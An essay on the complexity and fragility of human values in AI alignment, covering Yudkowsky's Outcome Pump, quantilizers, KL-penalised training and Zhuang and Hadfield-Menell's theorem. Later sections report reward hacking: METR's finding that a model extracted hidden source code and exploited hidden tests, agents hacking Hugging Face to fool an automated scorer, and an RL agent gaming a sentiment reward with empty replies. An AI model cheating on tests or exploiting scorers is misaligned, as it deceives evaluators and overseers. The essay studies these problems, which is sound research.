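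About a decade after the controversy, Michael Wade created strong group selection among flour beetles in the laboratory. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the groups he had selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those he had selected for small size averaged 20. According to Yudkowsky, adults in the small groups ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restraining their breeding. A person asked how a tribe should avoid famine might propose one child per couple. It wouldn't occur to him to propose that everyone have as many children as possible and eat the neighbors' daughters, but selection for small groups favors that solution at least as much.

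*Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* mentions that adult flour beetles eat eggs anyway, which makes the experiment a little less striking than it sounds. Wade's selection probably strengthened an existing habit, and a species without that habit might have responded differently. The gap between 178 and 20 also means that selection between groups can be powerful when someone imposes it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that biologists had revived group selection in a very different form. A commenter who edited a journal of evolutionary economics pointed him to a 2004 special issue on the conditions for group selection, while agreeing that Wynne-Edwards hadn't known those conditions. Hawkins goes further and looks for social and psychological reasons why biologists came to treat group selection as a heresy. If there were such reasons, bias may have affected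 both sides.

The idea that foxes would restrain their own breeding is still wrong. But Yudkowsky meant the story to apply to AI, where the comparison is weaker. Wynne-Edwards had no influence over how foxes behaved, but an engineer has a good deal of influence over what she builds. If she expects her system to be helpful because of how she trained it and how it did in tests, she may still be wrong, but she is reasoning from causes and not just from what she would like to be true.

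### One criterion, many desires

A reader, ShardPhoenix, thought the pebble parable was strained because the basis of human morality must be far more complicated than prime numbers. The pebble sorters' values are peculiar to them, but simple enough for a programmer to write down in a few lines. Yudkowsky also thought human values were more complicated than that, and had explained why in *Thou Art Godshatter* (November 2007).

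Natural selection promotes genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, either directly or by helping its relatives. Yet no human had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, and people who understand it still use condoms. Yudkowsky asked why evolution didn't produce creatures that care only about fitness and work out everything else. Such a creature would eat because food helps it to reproduce, give up sweets as soon as they stopped helping, and never invent birth control.

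He thought such a creature was possible in principle but that selection had no way to produce one. Selection can only modify what already exists, whereas a human engineer can redesign a whole system at once. For millions of years, the animals it modified were far too limited to reason that sugar in the autumn leads to fat in the winter, a mate in the spring and offspring in the summer. A reward close to the behavior worked because it didn't require that reasoning. An apple tastes good, and the animal only has to learn how to get more apples. When brains capable of long-range planning appeared, they planned how to get the same rewards.

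Yudkowsky called evolution a "blind idiot god" and used the word "godshatter" for the many desires that its single purpose, spreading genes, had produced in humans, including desires for food, sex, status, children, music and knowledge. On this view, a species with a different evolutionary history would have different desires, and there is no reason to expect that all human desires could be derived from any one of them.

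This makes complex values likely, but it doesn't establish how complex they are. A brain might begin with a few dozen built-in rewards and learn the rest from experience. The size of the genome sets a rough upper limit on the inborn part. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits, and most of those have little to do with motives. That is far less than a trillion bits, but still much more than a one-sentence statement of values would contain.

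### Why a single principle looks sufficient

In posts from late 2007, Yudkowsky used the term "fake utility functions" for the simple AI goals that people kept proposing to him. He thought these goals seemed to work because humans are very good at arguing from almost any criterion to the policy they already favor, perhaps because their ancestors had to persuade a tribe that its interests coincided with their own. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should maximize creativity. Asked what would become of ordinary people, he explains that the AI would keep them free and comfortable, because contented people have more ideas. His own concern for people led him to this answer, but an AI designed only to maximize creativity would have no such concern.

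Happiness is the most popular candidate for a single principle behind human values. In "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)", from November 2007, Yudkowsky replied that he would rather make a scientific discovery than take a pill that gave him the same joy. If the two are equally pleasant and he still prefers one, he must value something besides the pleasure. A hedonist can answer that he refuses the pill only because the thought of taking it displeases him now. Even if that displeasure moves him to refuse, avoiding it need not be his goal. Similarly, a parent who finds it painful to imagine her child's death wants more than to stop imagining it.

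Muehlhauser and Helm tested hedonism differently, by asking what an extremely powerful machine would do if it acted on it. A machine built to maximize pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny minds, each repeating one maximally pleasant experience forever. Most people recoil from this, but a committed hedonist can accept it and say that human intuitions are a bad guide to such an alien world.

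At that point the two sides are arguing about what is good, but the claim that human values are complex is about what people actually value. Hedonism could be the correct theory of the good even if most people care about many things besides pleasure. In that case, a machine that followed hedonism would create a world that hardly anyone wanted.

The hedonist's principle is also less simple than it sounds. Muehlhauser and Helm report an emerging view among neuroscientists that pleasure is not itself a sensation but a kind of gloss that "hotspots" in the brain add to sensations. Since the word "pleasure" leaves the question open in ordinary English, a programmer would have to decide whether only this gloss counts or whether any reward signal will do, including a number in a digital mind that a machine could simply raise to its maximum.

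### Measuring how complicated a value is

Yudkowsky called values complex in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, which is written $K$ in Legg and Hutter's formula. A string of 10 million identical bits has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, since few such sequences can be printed by a program much shorter than the sequence itself. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky applied this idea to all the judgments a person would make about what is better or worse. A brain is finite, so some finite program reproduces those judgments, but he saw no reason to think the program is short.

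Nobody can calculate the figure, and the evidence is indirect. Muehlhauser and Helm collected much of it from psychology. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph, sometimes secretly swapping it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and those who didn't explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One praised a woman's smile, although the woman he had picked looked solemn. In another study, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere of a patient whose hemispheres had been disconnected. He got up and, when asked why, said he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite studies in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgments. Those studies deserve less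 weight now, because other psychologists have had trouble reproducing some findings of this kind.

These experiments mainly suggest that people are bad at reporting what they want and why. That would make human values hard to write down, but it doesn't show that they are complex, because a person could have a single, simple motive and still be wrong about what it is.

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, offers more direct evidence. Some neurons in the primate brain fire at rates that reflect how much the animal expects to value each available action. These values are more complicated than a neat utility function, because at least two systems contribute to them. A habit-based system repeats whatever has brought rewards before, and a goal-directed one chooses actions based on the results it expects. The brain may also add up separate values for several properties of one object,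 and the total shifts with what the animal is looking at or thinks it owns. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that the values in the brain are dynamic, complex and hard to specify.

Muehlhauser and Helm are probably right, though complicated machinery can compute something simple. A pocket calculator uses thousands of transistors to do addition, which can be described in a paragraph. They themselves raise a possibility that weakens the case. If the goal-directed system is more consistent than the habits that interfere with it, each person may have something like a hidden utility function that her behavior expresses imperfectly. They also suggest that people's values might become simpler if they learned more and reflected. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at such extrapolated values. If reflection does simplify them, the history in *Thou Art Godshatter* accounts for the values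 people start with, but not necessarily the ones they would reach.

### A shorter description for a machine that knows people

Kolmogorov complexity assumes that the computer starts with only its programming language. If it already has useful information, the program can be far shorter. Suppose a machine has to serve Anna the dishes she would enjoy from a list of 1,000. If her tastes follow no pattern, describing them from scratch takes 1,000 bits, one yes or no for each dish. Now suppose the machine already has accurate models of 1,024 people, including Anna, and can predict whether each of them would enjoy a given dish. Ten bits are enough to identify her. Besides those bits, the program needs only a short instruction to look up the predictions for her and serve the dishes she would enjoy.

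The same relation holds for human values in general. Call the values $V$ and a good model of humans $M$. Then

$$K(V)\le K(M)+K(V\mid M)+c$$

where $K(V)$ is the length of the shortest description of the values from scratch, $K(V\mid M)$ is the length of the shortest description for a machine that already has the model, and $c$ is a small constant for joining the two programs. $K(V)$ can be enormous while $K(V\mid M)$ is small. The complexity hasn't vanished, since Anna's 1,000 yeses and noes are now inside the model. But someone who gives the machine its instructions doesn't have to supply them again.

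A short instruction can still be hard to get right. The machine could serve the dishes that Anna would enjoy, would *say* she enjoyed, or would order again, or those that would keep her healthy. Choosing among the four takes only two bits, but somebody has to know which one she means and where the model represents it. If the model is a large collection of unlabeled numbers, a short program that finds the right ones may exist without anyone being able to write it.

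Describing human values to a machine, at any length, doesn't make it care about them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay had never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He had meant that what people must get it to *want* is complex. A machine's knowledge of people may greatly shorten the description it needs without changing its goals.

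In 2008 Yudkowsky told his readers that they would have to build the ghost in the machine from scratch. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and the models get most of what they know from it. A language model is therefore certainly not a random draw from the space of possible minds, and the size of that space is a poor reason to expect its aims to be alien. Its model of people may also make $K(V\mid M)$, the information needed to specify human values $V$ given that model $M$, fairly small. This is why language models later became evidence in a dispute about how hard it is to specify values.

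The objection is only partly right, though. Human writing includes the words of nurses and swindlers, and a system that learns to predict it has to learn what each would say next, but doesn't have to share the aims of either. The rest of its training determines which of these patterns it follows when it acts. This is consistent with *Ghosts in the Machine*, in which Yudkowsky allowed that an AI's behavior could come from data as well as from code. A machine could acquire a conscience from human writing without any programmer specifying it, but it could acquire the swindler's habits in the same way.

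## The wish-granting machine and the problem of incomplete instructions

Even if a machine has learned a great deal about people, somebody still has to give it a goal, and the instruction will probably leave things out. Yudkowsky explained why he thought this dangerous in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007). The machine in the essay only makes some outcomes more likely. It isn't an AI and has no mind.

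### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky called the machine the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so if the owner chooses heads and then tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The owner can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chosen outcome is too improbable, the pump breaks down before that outcome occurs.

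In one scenario, the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He can't go in to get her, so he uses the pump, which doesn't accept requests in English. He holds up a photograph, lets the pump's scanners match it to his mother's body, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air, which satisfies his request because she is now far from the center of the building.

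The pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. Any future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to be reset, so he should almost never see an outcome bad enough to make him want to. But the setting only makes a button press unlikely, and a burning beam kills him as he reaches for the button. An engineer who lowers a system's score whenever a human objects creates a similar flaw, because the system can protect its score by preventing the objection.

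Suppose the owner tries again and rules out any future in which the building's materials scatter over a large volume. His mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He could rule out falls too, and so on. Yudkowsky cited the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to write wishes without loopholes. Their wish for immortality even limited serious illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in any year.

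Yudkowsky thought it was futile to patch the wish with prohibitions, because each one records only a single judgment by the machine's owner. The owner forbids blowing up a building with his mother inside because he foresees that she would die and doesn't want that, not because he already had a rule against it. A complete list of patches would need an entry for every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compared this to programming arithmetic by typing in one sum after another.

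Asking the pump to keep her alive wouldn't be enough either. The owner would also like her to escape without burns or terror. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather the dog lived. He might feel differently about the death of a convicted murderer, and differently again if the murderer died trying to rescue her. He can't know in advance which of his values will be relevant to what happens. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all of the owner's standards would be safe, and he wouldn't need to give it a specific wish.

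### How hard the pump pushes

The essay describes the pump precisely enough to write down what it does. Each time events run their course, outcome $o$ occurs with its ordinary probability $P(o)$ and escapes a reset with probability $1-r(o)$, where $r(o)$ is its reset probability. After a reset, everything starts again with the same odds. The probability that the owner ends up with outcome $o$ is therefore

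$$P'(o)=\frac{P(o)\,(1-r(o))}{\sum_{o'}P(o')\,(1-r(o'))}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Yudkowsky's coin example, the reset probability is 99 percent for heads and 1 percent for tails. Heads gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of tails, as he said.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone would ordinarily rescue the mother from the fire 1 time in 100, and that an explosion would throw her clear 1 time in 1,000,000. If the pump counts both as success and gives them the same reset probability, rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. But the explosion throws her much further. If the pump weights the greater distance a million times as heavily, rescue has a total weight of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the explosion has 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1, which makes the explosion 100 times as likely as rescue.

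The danger of a wish depends on how hard the machine pushes as well as on what the instruction omits, and a commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky had ignored this. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl people out, so a machine that pushes gently will nearly always produce a rescue. The commenter thought that only wishes for very improbable things were dangerous. Hardly any ordinary event could get the owner's mother 100 meters away within five seconds, but the fire brigade might do it within twenty minutes, even though the wish leaves out the same things in both cases.

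That seems right as a criticism of the claim that no wish is safe. Even Yudkowsky's example of a graded wish is fairly mild. He imagined a machine that produces money, with a reset probability of 99.999999 percent for $10 and 99.99999 percent for $100. Those figures favor the larger sum by only 10 to 1. If the machine ordinarily pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the owner will still nearly always get $10. The exploding gas main requires a reset probability that falls much more steeply with distance, or a wish for something that ordinary events almost never bring about.

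Other commenters replied that the ordinary probabilities depend on physics and may be nothing like what a bystander would expect. If no fire engine is on its way, a rescue in the next five minutes could be almost impossible. The pump might then be more likely to ignite some gas than to make a firefighter set out earlier. One commenter thought the most likely accident was a sensor fault that made the pump register a rescue that hadn't happened.

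Nobody can settle this for an imaginary machine, but for a real one, much depends on what it would do before anyone starts pushing it toward a goal. The short wish works when the push is gentle because the world already contains firefighters who care whether people live, and their values help make a rescue ordinarily much more likely than an explosion. The owner therefore doesn't have to describe those values to the pump.

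A reader suggested a crude way to limit how hard the machine pushes. The owner wishes only that he will press a button marked "satisfied", and resolves to press it if his mother is safe or if a die comes up six several times in a row. Six sixes in a row have a probability of 1 in 46,656. If the probability that his finger twitches and presses the button by accident is 1 in 1,000,000, the die is about 21 times as likely as a twitch to fulfill the wish. But he may get his sixes while his mother is still in the fire.

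### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, later worked out a more general limit. The institute's blog post about her work, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. Where a maximizer would take the best action, a quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent, in proportion to how likely each action was to begin with.

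If it picks from the top fraction $q$, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original distribution. So for any cost $C$ that is never negative,

$$E_{q}[C]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[C]$$

where $E_\gamma[C]$ is the expected cost of acting on the original distribution $\gamma$, and $E_q[C]$ is the expected cost of using the quantilizer. Suppose a human rescuer would blow up the building once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent would do so at most once in 10,000. The gentle version of the pump gives almost exactly this result, because the mother ordinarily gets out about 1 time in 100, and discarding all the other futures makes each remaining one about 100 times as likely.

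The attraction is that nobody has to identify the bad actions in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The random choice is very likely safe even if one can't tell which apple is rotten, while choosing the most extreme apple by some imperfect standard might produce a bad one every time.

But the same limit restricts what a quantilizer can achieve. Picking from the top 1 percent adds only about 6.6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power. If a person would stumble on the solution to some problem once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer can find it reliably only if it is allowed to make outcomes about a trillion times more likely. The guarantee is then worthless, because the one-in-a-million explosion could become certain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly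 concludes that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes is unlikely to be worth using as a safeguard, because it weakens all of the agent's planning.

MIRI also reported that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The increases in probability multiply with each decision. If an agent makes ten decisions and picks from the top 1 percent each time, a particular sequence of choices could become 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, times as likely as under the original distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. Even with one, it isn't clear how to train the agent, which a comment in a Forethought newsletter calls an open problem.

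### Penalties for straying from a trusted model

Companies that train language models commonly use a related method. They begin with a model that has learned to imitate human writing and examples of good answers. They then train it to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which has learned to predict what people prefer. Since the reward model makes mistakes, the training also penalizes the language model for moving too far from where it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective, which in slightly simplified form is

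$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence divides each answer's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over answers sampled from $\pi$.

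As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Like the Outcome Pump, this multiplies an ordinary probability by a factor that depends on the score. In the same example of the rescue and the explosion, the reward model might mistakenly score the explosion 13.8 points higher than the rescue. With $\beta$ at 1, the factor is about a million, which makes the explosion 100 times as likely as the rescue. With $\beta$ at 2, the factor falls to about 1,000, and the rescue is 10 times as likely as the explosion. But if the mistake is twice as large and $\beta$ is still 2, the explosion is again 100 times as likely as the rescue.

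So a fixed penalty protects only against errors up to a certain size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the penalty's effect depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If large errors are rare enough, engineers can loosen the penalty and get as much real benefit as they like. If they are more common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from, by behaving as before almost all the time and occasionally giving an answer that the reward model enormously overrates. Large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, but they warned that this might not be true of future sources of reward.

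Another problem remains even if the errors are small. The starting model only imitates people, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out simple behaviors that the people it imitates would never show. It therefore gives those behaviors a small probability, which further training can amplify. If the imitator gives some behavior a probability of 1 in 22,000, making that behavior certain incurs a penalty of about 10, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Once the model has switched to the new behavior, continuing it adds very little to the penalty.

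They tested this with an agent that wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a total KL allowance of 20, the agent used much of it early in the conversation to send empty replies. This led the student to do the same, and both kept sending empty replies until the conversation reached its maximum length. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher better than the silent one about 89 percent of the time.

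A rude teacher is much less serious than an exploding building, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way their theory describes. They propose using a system that imitates a trusted person and asks for help whenever it is unsure what that person would do. This solves the problem in theory, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute it.

### What helped in experiments from 2025 and 2026

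The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This can't make any answer more than $N$ times as likely as before. Even so, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a broad class of such methods follows a pattern already seen in practice, in which the true quality of the answers rises at first and then declines as selection gets stronger. ("Reward hacking" means raising a score by exploiting its flaws.) The paper proposes tuning the strength of selection so that it stops near the peak.

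*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried a softer selection, choosing at random but favoring high scores, on models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidates, this raised the rate of safe completion by 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8 percent without selection. Most of the gain disappeared when the preference for high scores was too weak. No single setting worked best for every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

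Other researchers have looked for something better than the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training toward regions where the reward model is more accurate. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, confined each update to directions found in training runs without cheating. The model then took longer to start exploiting shortcuts in mathematics problems. This delay is useful if training stops in time, but it doesn't solve the problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise concludes that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

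Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the patching that Yudkowsky thought futile. While one model trains, another reads samples of its answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the score but eventually made the answers worse on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue longer and produced better results. So an incomplete list of patches can be well worth having, at least when the failures are visible and someone can correct them before they do harm. The owner of the pump could not do this, because he learned about the gas main only after his mother was dead.

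### The letter and the intent of a task

These experiments mostly study small or artificial cases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, ran into the problem in June while trying to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

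| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Without the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so its decision about a few of them could change the result greatly. The gap between 11 and 270 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model cheats on most tasks.

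In August, METR investigated a more serious case, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were supposed to be solving problems in a cybersecurity test, some of which were impossible. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they looked for ways to get an automated scorer to accept cheats, and the attack became part of their research into how to exploit the scorer. By then, METR had documented 44 other incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That figure counts only known cases, so it can't show how often such incidents happen.

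Unlike the pump, a language model accepts English and can usually interpret it as people intend. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email gets a shorter email rather than a blank page. In May 2025 the LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* applied Yudkowsky's burning building to modern training. According to the post, failures of this kind had been very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but were "pretty uncommon in the LLM era". One reason it suggested was that training now changes a model's habits in small steps, so the model is unlikely to blow up a building unless something similar has worked before. A reader replied that the KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the original model, mostly keeps the sentences sounding natural, and that a model can still reason its way to blatant cheating in fluent prose.

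Both kinds of evidence fit the formula. When someone asks for a shorter email, the answer they want is already likely, so a gentle push is enough. An impossible problem has no honest solution, so even a gentle push toward a passing score can only favor cheating. The model could do some long, difficult tasks honestly but seldom does, and these fall between the two extremes. They are the tasks people most want capable AI to do, so the good record on emails is less reassuring than it looks.

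METR's definition of cheating at its tasks includes using strategies that a task forbids. In those cases, unlike in the story of the pump, the instructions stated the prohibition and the model violated it. METR thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help somewhat. But when a model ignores part of its instructions, making them longer doesn't help, and the remedy has to come from how the model was trained.

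## Whether a small error in values loses nearly everything

No training method is likely to give a machine exactly the values its makers intended, so a great deal depends on what a small error costs. If a machine with 99 percent of human values would produce a future 99 percent as good as the best one, engineers could aim roughly and accept the shortfall. Yudkowsky denied this in *Value is Fragile*, whose central sentence makes any worthwhile future depend on "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals.)

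### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky imagined three minds, each with nearly all human values. The first lacks only boredom, so it replays its best experience forever. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything outside it. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The third makes real discoveries but puts no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He wasn't sure this last mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

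Some readers will find this provincial, because they would gladly leave the future to a galaxy of beings quite unlike humans who find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome that galaxy too, including beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share. But anyone attracted to it is assuming that the aliens are conscious, enjoy their lives, don't repeat one moment forever and care about something besides their own sensations. Humans value those things, and a paperclip maximizer has no reason to bring them about. The wish to embrace strange minds is also a human value, which only some people hold.

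That is a good answer to someone who would trust any mind at all with the future, but it shows only that a good future needs some of what humans value. The stronger claim is that it needs nearly all of it in detail, and Yudkowsky limited that claim himself. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", though more than one possible blow would. In the comments he guessed that an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might or might not share human boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humor, but he never claimed that a future without humor would be worthless.

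Hanson commented that he had read and considered all of the posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values became unlikely only at the next stage. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky because people judge it by the values it gave them. This addresses only the first half of the question. Another commenter accepted that a carelessly chosen goal, relentlessly optimized, would probably make a dull universe, but he doubted that anything could optimize so relentlessly unless it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

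### Multiplying and adding

LessWrong's article *complexity of value* compares the fragility of value to dialing a phone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to her friend. A reader in a later discussion preferred the comparison to a phone book, since someone who loses one number out of ten can still call the other nine people. Which comparison is right depends on how separate goods combine into the value of a whole future.

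Suppose there are ten goods and ten units of resources to spend on them. If $x_i$ is the amount that goes to good $i$, two possible rules for the total value are

$$V_{\text{product}}=x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{sum}}=\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}+\cdots+\sqrt{x_{10}}$$

An optimizer that cares about all ten goods gives each one unit, so the product is 1 and the sum is 10. An optimizer that ignores the tenth good gives 10/9 of a unit to each of the others and nothing to the tenth. The product then falls to zero, while the sum falls only to 9 × √(10/9), or about 9.5, a loss of 5 percent.

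Undervaluing a good loses much less value than leaving it out, even if values multiply. Suppose the optimizer maximizes a product that uses the square root of the tenth amount instead of the amount itself. It then allocates about 0.53 units to the tenth good and 1.05 to each of the others. The true product is 0.84, so the mistake loses 16 percent of the value rather than all of it.

Human values probably combine both by multiplying and by adding. Conscious experience seems to multiply the rest, since friendship and music seem to be worth little in a universe where nobody is conscious. Humor looks more like one term in a sum. That would explain why losing some values would destroy nearly all the others' worth and losing others wouldn't. But it also means that Yudkowsky's three minds are a poor guide to the typical error, because each entirely lacks something that many people would regard as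 a multiplier.

### When an incomplete goal must end badly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving something a person values out of an AI's goal is certain to be disastrous. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. A robot receives a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and it changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

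The theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and reasonably good:

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

Here $s$ lists the amount of every attribute, $C(s)\le 0$ means that resources allow that combination, $U$ is the person's true utility and $u$ is any level of utility. The set must be compact for every $u$, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds and some attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough, the robot ends up pushing true utility to $u$ or below. Since $u$ can be as low as one likes, the damage is unlimited if the omitted attribute can fall indefinitely.

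The proof starts from the state in the set that scores highest on the proxy. From there, the robot can lower the omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state scores higher on the proxy than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set. A robot that raises the proxy as far as possible must therefore end up outside the set too.

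So omitting a value can still do great harm when values are added instead of multiplied. With the square roots, the neglected good could fall no lower than zero. Suppose instead that amounts can be negative, that the tenth good is freedom from pain, with severe pain counted as a negative amount, and that each good contributes $1-e^{-x_i}$ to the total. Ten goods at one unit each are worth about 6.3. If the optimizer ignores the tenth good and its amount falls only to zero, the total is still about 6.0. If its amount falls to −5, which frees five more units for the others, the total is about −140.

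Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a much milder example. A website ranks posts, and its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best possible ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. An optimizer that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is worse than the starting point if the site began with high diversity and well-being, but it is still 71 percent of the best result.

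Whether real omissions are more like the pain or the website depends partly on how bad things can get. A world without people contains no friendship but also no loneliness, so the loss may stop at zero. A loss that stops at zero doesn't satisfy the theorem's guarantee of arbitrarily low utility, but it would still make the future worthless if the missing good multiplies the value of the others.

The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. A reader of the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide, though nobody is trying to maximize it. Useful by-products could similarly preserve something that a goal leaves out. Someone replied that industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature, so a good the goal omits is unlikely to appear by luck. Still, some goods support one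 another. For example, a machine that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them healthy, at least until it could replace them.

The most questionable condition is probably that the proxy never changes. (The model also requires the robot to optimize completely, and weaker optimization can be far safer.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes improve if the person can keep rewriting the goal to name the attributes she currently cares about most. Each small step then improves the world, provided the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change things faster than she can respond. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. This solves the problem in theory, but such a robot is hard to build because nobody can list everything it must leave alone.

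The theorem therefore supports Yudkowsky's conclusion about a machine that people launch once and can't correct, but it gives no reason to expect disaster from an imperfect goal that people can still revise.

### What makes an error small

*On the fragility of values* offers a different reason for thinking that fragility depends on the kind of mistake. It describes a utility function $U$ that equals the lowest of a hundred components, such as love, friendship and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI has no reason to raise it above zero, and $U$ is then zero however much love there is. But now suppose they include everything and add an error $W$, which is always between 0 and 1. If $a$ is the best outcome according to $U$, and the AI chooses $b$ because it has the highest value of $U+W$, then

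$$U(b)\ \ge\ U(a)+W(a)-W(b)\ \ge\ U(a)-1$$

The AI loses at most one unit of utility. If the best outcome is worth thousands, nobody would notice.

(Few people would want an AI to use the lowest component as its only guide. One reader objected that it might refuse to make nearly all the components a thousand times larger because this would reduce another by 0.001 percent.)

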